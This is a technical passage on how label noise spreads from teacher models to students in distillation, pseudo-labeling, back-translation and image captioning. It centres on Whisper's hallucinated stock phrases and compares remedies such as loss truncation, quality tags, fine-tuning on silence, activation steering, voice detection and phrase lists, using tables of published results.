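In distillation, a large model labels the training inputs and a smaller, faster model learns to reproduce its output. Pseudo-labeling extends this to speech recordings that never had a usable transcript, and a captioning model can do the same for images. In back-translation, a model produces the inputs instead of the targets. To train a German-to-English model, a developer has another model translate English text that has no German translation, then uses the machine-made German as the input and the original English as the target.

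### Why a teacher's habit is patterned noise

Suppose a teacher has learned how often each transcript accompanies silence in the earlier examples with 100 silent clips, and now relabels those clips. The new labels depend on the decoding method and on whether the wrong labels repeat. The first row assumes that the 60 wrong lines all begin differently.

| Original labels | New labels, greedy decoding | New labels, sampling |
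|---|---|---|
| 40 empty, 60 different wrong lines | 100 empty | About 40 empty, 60 wrong lines |
| 40 empty, 45 lines of thanks, 15 unrelated lines | 100 "Thank you for watching" | About 40 empty, 45 lines of thanks, 15 unrelated lines |

With greedy decoding, the teacher removes scattered errors, so its student gets better labels than the teacher had. But it also labels all 100 clips "Thank you for watching", when only 15 had that label originally. The student's training data then contains no evidence that silence should have an empty transcript, and adding more clips labeled by the same teacher would not change that.

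Some developers also train the student on the teacher's probabilities, which still favor the empty transcript 40% of the time. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, combined the two methods to make a compact version of Whisper. They gave a weight of 1.0 to the log loss on the teacher's written label and 0.8 to a term that pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For the first token of a silent clip in the second row, the total loss is lowest when the student gives "Thank" a probability of

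(0.8 × 0.45 + 1.0 × 1) / 1.8 = 0.76

and the end of the text 0.18. The teacher's own probabilities were 0.45 and 0.40, so the student would be more firmly committed to the error than the teacher was.

Both effects appear in real student models. In *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper* (2024), Thorbecke, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues trained small speech recognizers from scratch on Whisper's labels for the read-aloud sentences of Common Voice. They first deleted labels with signs of hallucination, such as one word repeated several times or an implausible number of words per second. The table shows the students' word error rates.

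| Language | Hours of audio | Labels from the smallest Whisper | Labels from Whisper large-v3 | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 1,200 | 41.1% | 12.8% | 4.9% |
| English | 1,000 | 21.5% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| German | 600 | 25.7% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| French | 600 | 33.8% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Spanish | 317 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Italian | 200 | 32.2% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

The smallest Whisper model's published error rates are 51.0% for Catalan and 28.8% for English, so its students seem to make fewer mistakes than it does. The comparison is loose because the published figures come from an earlier version of Common Voice, and the students trained on recordings like those in the test. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) cites a similar result for Arabic, where a student of Whisper beat its teacher on average across several dialects.

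Catalan has the most audio but also the largest gap between machine and human labels. Scattered mistakes should mostly average out over 1,200 hours, so much of the gap probably comes from mistakes Whisper makes consistently. Mixing in 100 hours of human-labeled speech helped students of the smallest Whisper, lowering the Italian error rate from 32.2% to 19.8%, but it did not help students of large-v3 in any of the six languages.

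### Amplification in translation

Raunak and colleagues measured how many hallucinations a teacher adds when the noise in its own training data is known. They reused their translation models, each trained on either clean data or data with one of the four noise shapes. For distillation, each German-English model retranslated the roughly 160,000 German sentences in the clean corpus.

To count hallucinations automatically, they scored how well each translation matched its source in meaning and took the worst 1%. Within that group, they counted a translation as a hallucination if the model had also given it to a different source sentence, or if it repeated a four-word sequence at least two times more than the source did. The table lists these estimates and all translations that several sources shared, whatever their match score.

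| Noise in the teacher's data | Distillation: shared translations | Distillation: estimated hallucinations | Back-translation: shared translations | Back-translation: estimated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (original corpus) | 1,900 | 41 | – | – |
| None | 2,310 | 120 | – | – |
| Unique-unique | 2,394 | 119 | 7,592 | 5,009 |
| Unique-repeated | 3,090 | 688 | 176,184 | 7,280 |
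| Repeated-unique | 2,365 | 124 | 67 | 3 |
| Repeated-repeated | 2,411 | 136 | 65 | 12 |

Even the clean teacher raised the estimate from 41 to 120. Part of that rise may be harmless, because a model tends to translate similar sentences identically, while human translators vary their wording. Three of the noisy teachers produced estimates close to the clean teacher's, but the one trained on repeated targets raised the estimate to 688.

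For back-translation, English-German teacher models translated a million new English sentences by sampling. The detector checks only the worst 1%, so it can report at most 10,000 hallucinations, and this limit probably hides most of the damage from repeated targets. The teacher trained on repeated targets gave 176,184 sentences a translation that it also gave to others. That is almost 18% of its output, although only about 12% of its training pairs were bad. The two teachers trained on repeated sources each produced fewer than 70 such translations. The new sentences came from the same series of datasets as the bad pairs, which may be why the model trained on repeated targets treated so many of them like bad pairs.

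Raunak and colleagues did not run a clean teacher for back-translation, so the four counts have no baseline. They also do not explain why the unique-unique teacher, whose bad targets were all different, produced thousands of shared translations.

The detector also misses fluent inventions that occur only once, and it misses most loops because few of them fall in the worst 1%. The four back-translation teachers produced 315 translations with suspicious repetition, and the detector counted two of them. Some of the translations it counts may be acceptable, since every corpus has a worst 1%.

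No one trained a student on these datasets, so the experiment shows amplification in the data but not in a second model. The earlier results suggest that a student distilled from the teacher trained on repeated targets would copy those targets, because distillation again pairs many different sources with the same few targets. In back-translation, the repeated machine text becomes the input and is paired with many different real sentences. In the earlier results, this repeated-unique pattern mostly produced loops.

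### From Whisper to its students

Whisper is the most widely used teacher model in open speech recognition, and its third version was trained partly on labels generated by the second, large-v2. Gandhi and colleagues also used large-v2 to relabel 21,170 hours of speech from nine public collections. According to Zolkepli, the developers of Kotoba-Whisper used the same method for Japanese. *Granary* covers 25 languages, and NVIDIA used it to train two further models, which Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*.

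| Model or collection | Source of the labels | Protection against bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Distil-Whisper | Whisper large-v2 | Drops a clip if the label differs from the existing transcript by more than 10% |
| Kotoba-Whisper | Whisper large-v3 | Same recipe as Distil-Whisper |
| Granary | Whisper large-v3 | Voice and language detection; rules against repetition, very long words, listed phrases and unusual speaking rates |
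| Canary-1B-v2 | Granary, plus 227,000 hours with human labels | Granary's filters, plus 36,000 hours of speech-free audio with empty transcripts |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | The speech-recognition part of Canary's data | Granary's filters |

Distil-Whisper's filter compares each label with a transcript from another source. It discarded 45.4% of the data, but most of the benefit came from removing the worst labels. In short training runs, the average word error rate was 13.4% without a filter, 12.1% after Gandhi and colleagues removed the 6.2% of clips with the largest disagreement, and 11.4% with the final cutoff.

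Granary could not rely on such a comparison because much of its audio came from YouTube, where it treated even hand-made captions as unreliable. It used Whisper to transcribe that audio again, which replaced the varied mistakes of many uploaders with the recurring mistakes of one model. Granary's phrase lists are meant to catch them, and include "Thank you very much" and the French subtitle credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada". The lists miss any phrase not on them and may delete real speech.

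An earlier set of Whisper labels for speeches in the European Parliament omitted the end of some clips. In one example, the label left out the chair's thanks and the announcement that the debate was closed. Granary's voice detection recovered these words by leaving a 0.4-second margin around the detected speech. A student model trained on the shorter label would have learned to skip them.

Later steps can pass an error on again. Granary's developers used one language model to correct the punctuation in Whisper's transcripts and another to translate the transcripts into English. If Whisper added a sentence that nobody spoke and the filters missed it, the second model would translate it, and a student model for speech translation would learn that translation as a correct target.

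### Does filtering teach a student to stay silent?

Zolkepli argues that filtering removes examples of Whisper's errors without correcting the behavior that produces them. When a filter finds "Thank you for watching" over music, it deletes the audio along with the text, so the student model is never trained on that clip with the correct, empty transcript. Cutting the recordings to the speech has already removed most other speech-free audio. The student therefore learns from the cases that Whisper got right and, in Zolkepli's view, inherits Whisper's behavior in all other cases.

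The first half of this argument follows from how the filters work. The second half is less certain. A student trained without examples of silence may behave unpredictably on silence, but something else must cause it to produce Whisper's particular phrases. Distil-Whisper has such a cause, because Gandhi and colleagues copied Whisper's entire encoder and initialized the student's two decoder layers with the first and last layers of Whisper's decoder. Parakeet and Canary did not start from Whisper's parameters, so they can acquire its behavior only through labels that passed the filters.

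The type of decoder should matter too. Parakeet uses a transducer, which, like a CTC model, can output a blank for any short stretch of audio, so it learns from ordinary pauses between words to write nothing. Zolkepli's argument applies more strongly to Distil-Whisper and Canary, whose decoders are more like Whisper's.

Gandhi and colleagues compared Distil-Whisper with its teachers on four collections of long recordings. The table shows averages over the four.

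| Measure | Whisper large-v2 | Its student | Whisper medium | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 23,792 | 18,503 | 23,549 | 18,918 |
| Substituted words | 3.9% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Omitted words | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Word error rate | 11.7% | 11.6% | 12.3% | 12.4% |

Both students inserted fewer words and repeated themselves less than their teachers, without omitting more speech. This suggests that a student doesn't inherit its teacher's full tendency to invent text. The smaller decoder alone probably doesn't explain the drop in repetition, because Whisper large-v3-turbo also has a shortened decoder and was much more prone to runaway repetition than large-v3 in Zolkepli's tests with repeated speech.

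But these recordings are mostly speech, and the inserted words include ordinary mistakes as well as invented sentences. The figures don't measure what the students write for a clip of pure music. All four models also used a fast method that transcribes overlapping pieces of a recording separately. With Whisper's own slower procedure and its safeguards, large-v2 had an error rate of 10.4%, lower than its student's 11.6%, and it may also have invented less text.

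Zolkepli measured five Whisper checkpoints on audio without speech, but not Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper, Canary or Parakeet. The claim that these four inherited the problem is therefore an inference from how their developers prepared the data.

To counter hallucinations that Canary might inherit from Whisper's labels, Sekoyan and colleagues also added the kind of training examples that Zolkepli says are missing. They recovered 36,000 hours of speech-free audio that Granary's filters had removed and paired it with empty transcripts. This audio makes up about 2% of Canary's training data, but its share of the silent clips matters more for a student model. If the filters removed nearly all invented text, almost every speech-free clip in the data now has the correct target, an empty transcript.

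This remedy depends on another machine-made label, the decision that a clip contains no speech. If the filters discarded quiet or heavily accented speech along with the music, the empty transcripts would teach Canary to ignore such speech. Researchers could test Zolkepli's argument cleanly by training two student models that differ only in whether their training data includes the discarded clips, with empty transcripts that have been checked, and comparing the models on silence and quiet speech.

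### Generated captions

Machine-written captions can repair alt-text that is irrelevant, very short or about something not visible in the image. Wei and colleagues told their captioning model to trust the image whenever it conflicted with the old text. The new captions were on average four times as long as the originals and matched the images better according to OpenAI's CLIP. To find out how many to use, they trained models on different mixtures:

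| Share of generated captions | ImageNet accuracy | Matching images and captions | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 28.6 | 36.8 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| 50% | 40.9% | 35.7 | 39.8 |
| 75% | 40.2% | 37.3 | 39.9 |
| 100% | 35.3% | 33.7 | 36.9 |

The best mixtures contained 50% to 75% generated captions. Replacing every caption still improved image-caption matching, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy and barely changed the average. It also discards the variety of human wording and the names and places that appear only in the alt-text.

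Very detailed captions can make training too easy. Wei and colleagues compared training on full generated descriptions, short generated texts and random excerpts from the full descriptions. The version with the lowest training loss had the worst ImageNet accuracy, and the one with the highest loss had the best. If a caption lists every object in a picture, a model can match the caption to the picture without learning to recognize any one object well.

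The benefit for ImageNet also seems to shrink as the dataset grows. Nguyen and colleagues tested generated captions in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023). According to figures that Wei and colleagues quote, their method raised ImageNet accuracy over DataComp's best original filter from 3.9% to 7.6% on the smallest pool and from 29.7% to 31.0% on the middle one. On a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 59.8%, although the average over all tests rose from 53.7 to 55.1. Wei and colleagues' own captions, without their extra training losses, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on the two smaller pools but lowered it by 1.0 on the largest. Performance at matching images with captions improved at all three sizes. A plausible reason is that a large enough web collection already has many usable captions for common objects, so the loss of variety from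 replacing them outweighs the gain in caption accuracy.

Generated captions can also carry the captioning model's mistakes into the next model. Wei and colleagues warn of this in pipelines where one model describes the image and a language model then merges the description with the alt-text. The language model doesn't receive the image, so it can't determine which of two conflicting texts is wrong. Their own pipeline gives one model both the image and the alt-text, which removes the separate merging step but not the model's own errors. That model may also copy a wrong name or date from the alt-text, since nothing in the image contradicts it.

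One of their results may reflect such a weakness. Training with the new captions raised CLIP's score on telling which object in a picture has which property from 54.2 to 59.8. Its score on how objects relate to each other, such as which one is on top, went from 53.2 to 52.4, close to the 50 expected from guessing. The captioning model may describe relations unreliably, but CLIP models generally struggle with them, and a difference of 0.8 could be chance.

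Misread images would be a more serious case. Many vision-language models name the written word instead of the object when the two conflict. If such a model captioned photographs of fruit with misleading stickers, it would tend to make the same mistake each time, and a CLIP model trained on the captions would learn to associate the fruit with the wrong names. Developers use CLIP models as image encoders in new captioning models, so the error could return in the next round of captions. A filter based on CLIP scores would probably let the wrong captions through.

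## Training and decoding methods that correct the behavior

Filters miss some errors, and a developer who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data. The remaining options are to change how the model learns from bad examples, adjust the model after training, or correct its output.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto designed loss truncation for data with many invalid targets, such as the Gigaword headlines. The method has three steps:

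1. Train on all the data with the ordinary log loss. Early losses are high for every example, so they can't yet identify the bad ones.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that separates the highest share c from the rest.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff.

For the headlines, they set c to 60%, well above the 35% they had judged to contain facts missing from the article. Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline the article supported. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human originals. However, for the truncated model, the researchers also sampled many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. They did not report the same selection for the ordinary model, so the ratings don't show how much of the gain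 came from truncation.

Truncation works only if bad targets have a higher loss than good ones. In the earlier table of 100 silent clips, the 15 unrelated lines each have a loss of 4.61, "Thank you for watching" has 1.90 and the empty transcript has 0.92. Dropping the 15% of examples with the highest loss removes the unrelated lines and leaves 40 empty transcripts and 45 lines of thanks. Greedy decoding still starts with "Thank", now with a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.45. If 60 of the clips had the same subtitle credit and the other 40 were empty, the credit would have a loss of 0.51 and the empty transcript 0.92, so truncation would drop the empty transcripts first, even though they are correct.

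A real corpus also contains ordinary speech alongside the silent clips. An accurate transcript of 80 tokens with a loss of 0.2 per token has a total loss of 16, far more than any of the stock phrases. A cutoff on total loss would therefore discard many good transcripts before it removed any stock phrases.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption on five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was not in the source. In Cochrane, a set of medical abstracts with plain-language summaries, some summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that is not in the abstract. Models trained on these summaries learned to write the phrase with wrong dates.

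After one pass through the Cochrane data, summaries with unsupported details had an average loss of 0.651, compared with 0.437 for the others. The two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. Flores and Cohan therefore tried a second version that ranks examples only by the loss on names, dates and similar details. The table shows the share of outputs with a hallucination.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by details only |
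|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

The second version probably works on Cochrane because the date varies while the words around it stay the same, so a model can predict "The evidence is current to" but not the month that follows. A subtitle credit has no such unpredictable part. Truncation barely helped on XSum, where the unsupported details were themselves predictable and the model had a lower loss on them (0.946) than on supported details (1.354).

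The drop in hallucinations on Cochrane came with less overlap between the model's summaries and the human ones. The ROUGE score, which measures this overlap, fell from 44.7 with ordinary training to 37.6 with truncation and 21.8 with the second version. Hallucinations may have dropped partly because the summaries contain less.

### Labeling the noise and asking for clean output

A model can also train on the bad examples with a label that marks them as bad. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tried this on WikiBio, where a model turns a table of facts about a person into the opening sentence of a biography. According to earlier work she cites, 62% of the human-written sentences contain information not in the table.

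Two scores measure the noise in each training example, which pairs a table with a sentence. The simpler score is the share of words in the sentence that don't occur in the table. The other compares two models of the same design, only one of which receives the table. A word counts as noise if the model with the table guesses it wrong and gives it a lower probability than the model without the table does. Suppose the sentence describes "a French writer" and the table lists the profession but not the nationality. After "a", the model with the table expects "writer". The model without it gives any nationality a small but higher probability, so "French" counts as noise.

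Fillippova divided the examples into five groups by score and put a tag for the group in front of each table. To generate a sentence, she always supplied the tag for the cleanest group. Human raters judged the results for 200 tables:

| Model | Fully faithful to the table | Fully or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
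| Tags from comparing models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The tagged models were more accurate and mentioned nearly as many facts. Training on only the cleanest 20% of the data worked much less well. That model scored 31.9 BLEU, compared with 41.0 for the untagged model, and left out more of the table by an automatic measure. The noisy sentences evidently still help a model learn to write biographies.

Neither score would detect a repeated subtitle credit. Word overlap doesn't work for audio because it requires the input and output to share a vocabulary. The comparison of models fails for the same reason as loss truncation. If credits are the most common target for silence, the model that receives the audio predicts the credit correctly, so the credit is tagged as clean. Labels that record the fault directly, such as SDXL's crop coordinates, avoid this problem.

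### Quality tags in language-model pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of web text. They put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence, depending on how toxic an automatic classifier rated it. When they started generation with the "good" tag, the output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. The tagged model predicted the last word of a passage and performed several language-understanding tasks about as well as the untagged one. Since the same classifier assigned the tags and graded the output, the model may partly have learned what that classifier misses.

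The tags worked better when introduced earlier. In a second experiment, the researchers tagged text containing personal information such as names and phone numbers. The score for leaking such information was 0.0013 when the model trained with tags throughout, and 0.0018 when it trained with them only in the second half.

But a model trained this way still learns to write the bad text, because it has to predict the sentences after the "bad" tag. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that produce toxic replies. The tagged model's toxicity score stayed up to ten times lower than the untagged model's, but it was still rising when the search ended.

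Later work varies the form of the tag. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages, then uses a beam search that avoids continuations likely to produce the token. *Introspective X Training* (2026) begins each document with either one of five quality labels, from low to high, or a written critique that explains the rating.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why context can push a model back toward unwanted text. An ordinary model has to infer what kind of page it is continuing. Suppose it gives an insult a probability of 0.5 on an abusive forum and 0.001 elsewhere. If the context makes an abusive forum 2% likely, the probability of an insult is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.011. If a few abusive sentences raise that 2% to 90%, the probability of an insult rises to 0.45. A signal that fixed the kind of text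 as non-abusive would keep the probability at 0.001, but a tag in the text can't guarantee this because the model treats it as more context.

Their models therefore receive the signal through a separate encoder that the text can't alter. The signal describes the upcoming passage with a selection from 844 features instead of a single good-or-bad label. During training, the researchers also spliced together passages from different documents to make the preceding text a poorer guide than the signal. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted prompts optimized to undo the steering better than open models of similar size did, and a 400-million-parameter version beat an ordinary model of matching size and training. These tests cover deliberate attacks, so they don't show how well the method prevents errors from accidental noise.

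### Fine-tuning Whisper on silence and on spoken stock phrases

Tags have to be in place during training. The most direct way to correct a finished model is to train it further on the right targets, as OpenAI did to stop early Whisper models from guessing speakers' names. To stop a model from inventing text, the obvious targets are empty transcripts for audio without speech.

Zolkepli argues that non-speech examples alone teach a model to write less of everything. His main example is the Malaysian version of Whisper large-v3-turbo, whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 8.5% of 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector found no speech. But when a speaker actually said one of Whisper's stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase correctly 41.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the original turbo model. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker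 repeated a word or phrase.

The missing examples, in Zolkepli's view, are recordings in which someone actually says "Thank you for watching". He took the phrases that occurred at least twice in his list of known inventions and had text-to-speech software read them aloud. After he removed clips that a speech recognizer could not match to the phrase, 29,112 remained in 83 languages, of which he used 22,845 for training. He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each on two datasets:

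| Dataset | Clips | Share with an empty transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech audio plus some speech, mostly Malay | 36,183 | 77% |
| The same, plus the spoken stock phrases | 59,028 | 47% |

Thirty of the configurations trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and three updated the whole model. The next table shows three of the adapter pairs, all with the highest learning rate. The second column is the share of the 4,421 voice-free recordings for which the model wrote words. The last column is the average character error rate on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud, across 58 languages, including several that Whisper can barely transcribe.

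| Model | Words on voice-free recordings | Spoken stock phrases recovered | English WER | Error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Small adapter, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Small adapter, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Medium adapter, without | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Medium adapter, with | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
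| Large adapter, without | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Large adapter, with | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Adding the spoken phrases made the model write less on voice-free audio in 31 of the 33 pairs and recover more real phrases in 32. The two exceptions on voice-free audio are the medium and large adapters in the table. Without the phrases, these wrote very little on such audio but lost much of their ability to transcribe speech. Zolkepli's preferred model, the medium adapter with the phrases, wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, compared with 26 for the original model. It still wrote words for nearly half of the real voice-free recordings, so the short room-tone test understates the remaining problem.

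All 66 fine-tuned models did worse than the original on FLEURS. The best had an average error rate of 38.1%, compared with 30.5% for the original. English accuracy hardly changed in most of them, so a developer who tested only English would have missed the decline. Zolkepli trained each model for only 1,000 steps and leaves open whether longer training would restore the lost accuracy.

Training loss was misleading too. The adapters trained without the phrases were worse at transcribing them, but ended with a median loss of 0.322, about half that of the adapters trained with the phrases (0.621). Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so a dataset made up mostly of them produces a low loss.

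The experiment leaves open whether the model must be trained on speech containing the same phrases it hallucinates. The added clips also lowered the share of empty transcripts from 77% to 47% and brought in speech in dozens of languages. These changes alone could explain much of the improvement in phrase recovery and FLEURS results, though Zolkepli considers the lower share of empty transcripts part of how the method works. A third dataset with the same number of clips, voices and languages but unrelated sentences would show whether the choice of phrases matters. The recovery test also uses synthetic speech from the same process as the training clips, so the gain on real speakers may be smaller.

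### Changing a few heads, or only the activations

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller part of large-v3, attention heads 1, 6 and 11 in each decoder layer, using only 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the model wrote text for 15.51% of the UrbanSound8K clips, down from 99.97%, and outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Its word error rate on clear audiobook recordings rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they trained the whole decoder on the same data, the model wrote text for only 0.01% of the clips, but its word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%, the score of a model that never writes anything.

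This seems to conflict with Zolkepli's finding that adapters limited to attention heads never got below 76% on voice-free recordings without ruining the model. The two studies used different audio, and Zolkepli's recordings were mostly ones that large-v3 had already failed on. His training data also contained speech, which works against teaching the model to output nothing. Wang and colleagues checked accuracy only on LibriSpeech, so we don't know how their method affects the transcription of other languages, long recordings with pauses, or speakers who really say "thank you".

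Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala leave the weights alone and edit the decoder's activations while it runs. They compared the activations for non-speech clips on which Whisper invents text with those for non-speech clips on which it correctly writes nothing, and extracted the few directions in which the two groups differ most. If the rows of a matrix B are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the method replaces an activation h with

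h − α(hBᵀ)B

Setting α = 1 removes h's components along those directions entirely. For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions in layer 28 of the decoder.

To protect speech, the method first runs Whisper normally. It runs Whisper again with the directions removed only if the no-speech token has a probability of at least 0.05. The second run raises that probability for most non-speech clips, and the software discards the text if the probability exceeds 0.6. As described, this step ignores how probable the written tokens are. Whisper's usual rule keeps text with a high average token probability, so the method might remove fewer stock phrases in standard software.

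In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) intervene even earlier, in the audio encoder. They pass its activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then shift the ten features that best predict whether Whisper's filters will let text through for a non-speech clip. A simpler version that shifts the activations directly lowered the hallucination rate only from 96% to 90%.

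The table compares the three methods for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and on clear English audiobooks. The rates before each correction differ because the studies counted invented text differently.

| Method | Invented text, before | After | English WER, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Removing decoder directions (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
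| Shifting encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% | 30.68% | 2.11% | 2.38% |

Removing decoder directions leaves the smallest amount of invented text, but it also made Whisper reject 2.86% of the audiobook clips as containing no speech, or 10.5% without the check on the no-speech probability. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not test other languages or long recordings.

Aparin and colleagues also tested their method on Chinese sentences from FLEURS. The character error rate rose from 9.3% to 42.9%, although English errors had increased only slightly. They attribute part of the rise to the autoencoder, which had not been trained on Chinese speech. The other two methods may not have this problem, since they use no autoencoder, but nobody has published a test of this.

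### Voice detection, phrase lists and decoding settings

Many developers leave the model unchanged and control its input or output. Barański and colleagues compared several such measures by adding non-speech sound to 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribes correctly, as in their earlier experiment. The table shows word error rates for Whisper large-v3 when the sound did not overlap the speech and when it did.

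| Measure | WER, no overlap | WER, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Beam size of 1 | 107.2% | 112.3% |
| Skipping long silences around suspected hallucinations | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero voice detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero, then removing loops and listed phrases | 6.5% | 9.4% |

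The voice detectors cut out everything they don't classify as speech and pass the rest to Whisper. The choice of detector matters, since the better one left an eighth as many errors as the other. Voice detection also did well in tests by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala. A system with a detector wrote text for an average of 5.2% of clips in three sound collections, close to the 4.1% of their own method, and made fewer errors on audiobooks than plain Whisper.

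Detectors still let some noise through. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a later version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50. The model is as likely as before to write text for any noise that gets through. Detectors can also cut out quiet speech, and the transcript then contains no sign that anything is missing.

Barański and colleagues correct the finished transcript by collapsing loops of repeated text and then deleting every phrase on a list of known hallucinations. To avoid deleting ordinary English, they listed only phrases that Whisper had hallucinated more than four times and to which a simple language model assigned low probability. This rule leaves out "thank you", the most common hallucination at almost a quarter of their count. It includes "thanks for watching", so the method would delete a presenter's real goodbye. Their test could hardly measure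 such wrong deletions because it used 80 short recordings of people reading sentences aloud.

How well a list works depends on which invented phrases were used to build it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from 1,200 clips, but it lowered the rate of invented text on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%. A longer list catches more invented text but also matches more real speech. Zolkepli's long list matched about half of large-v3's outputs for his voice-free recordings, but also roughly a fifth of the outputs for clips with speech. He concludes that such a list is safe only for audio already known to contain no speech. Barański and colleagues suggest also aligning a suspected phrase with the audio and deleting it only if the sounds fit badly or have implausible lengths.

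### Does the model still associate silence with the phrase?

A fix can weaken the unwanted behavior a model has learned or only keep it out of the model's output. The difference matters when someone runs the same model in other software, trains it further, or uses it to label data for another model.

| Method | Learned association | When the phrase can return |
|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | Weakened only if the phrase has a high loss | When the phrase is common enough to predict |
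| Noise labels and quality tags | Kept, but tied to a tag | When the tag is wrong or the context outweighs it |
| Fine-tuning | Weakened by an unknown amount | On audio unlike the new training clips |
| Removing directions or shifting features | Unchanged in the weights | When the software doesn't apply the edit |
| Voice detection | Unchanged | When the detector takes noise for speech |
| Phrase lists | Unchanged | When the wording isn't on the list |

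Only fine-tuning changes a finished model itself, but the published results don't show how much it changes the model's probabilities. They count how often the model writes particular words, mostly with greedy decoding, where a small shift in probability can change the count completely. In the earlier example, changing three of the 100 labels was enough to take the model from always making the error to never making it. With sampling, that corrected model would still write a line of thanks in 42% of attempts.

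Comparing the probability the model gives to the phrases before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the association remains. Repeating the tests with sampling and wider beams would also show this, and Zolkepli has planned those tests but not run them. A stricter test would be to train the corrected model further on ordinary speech and see whether the phrases come back.
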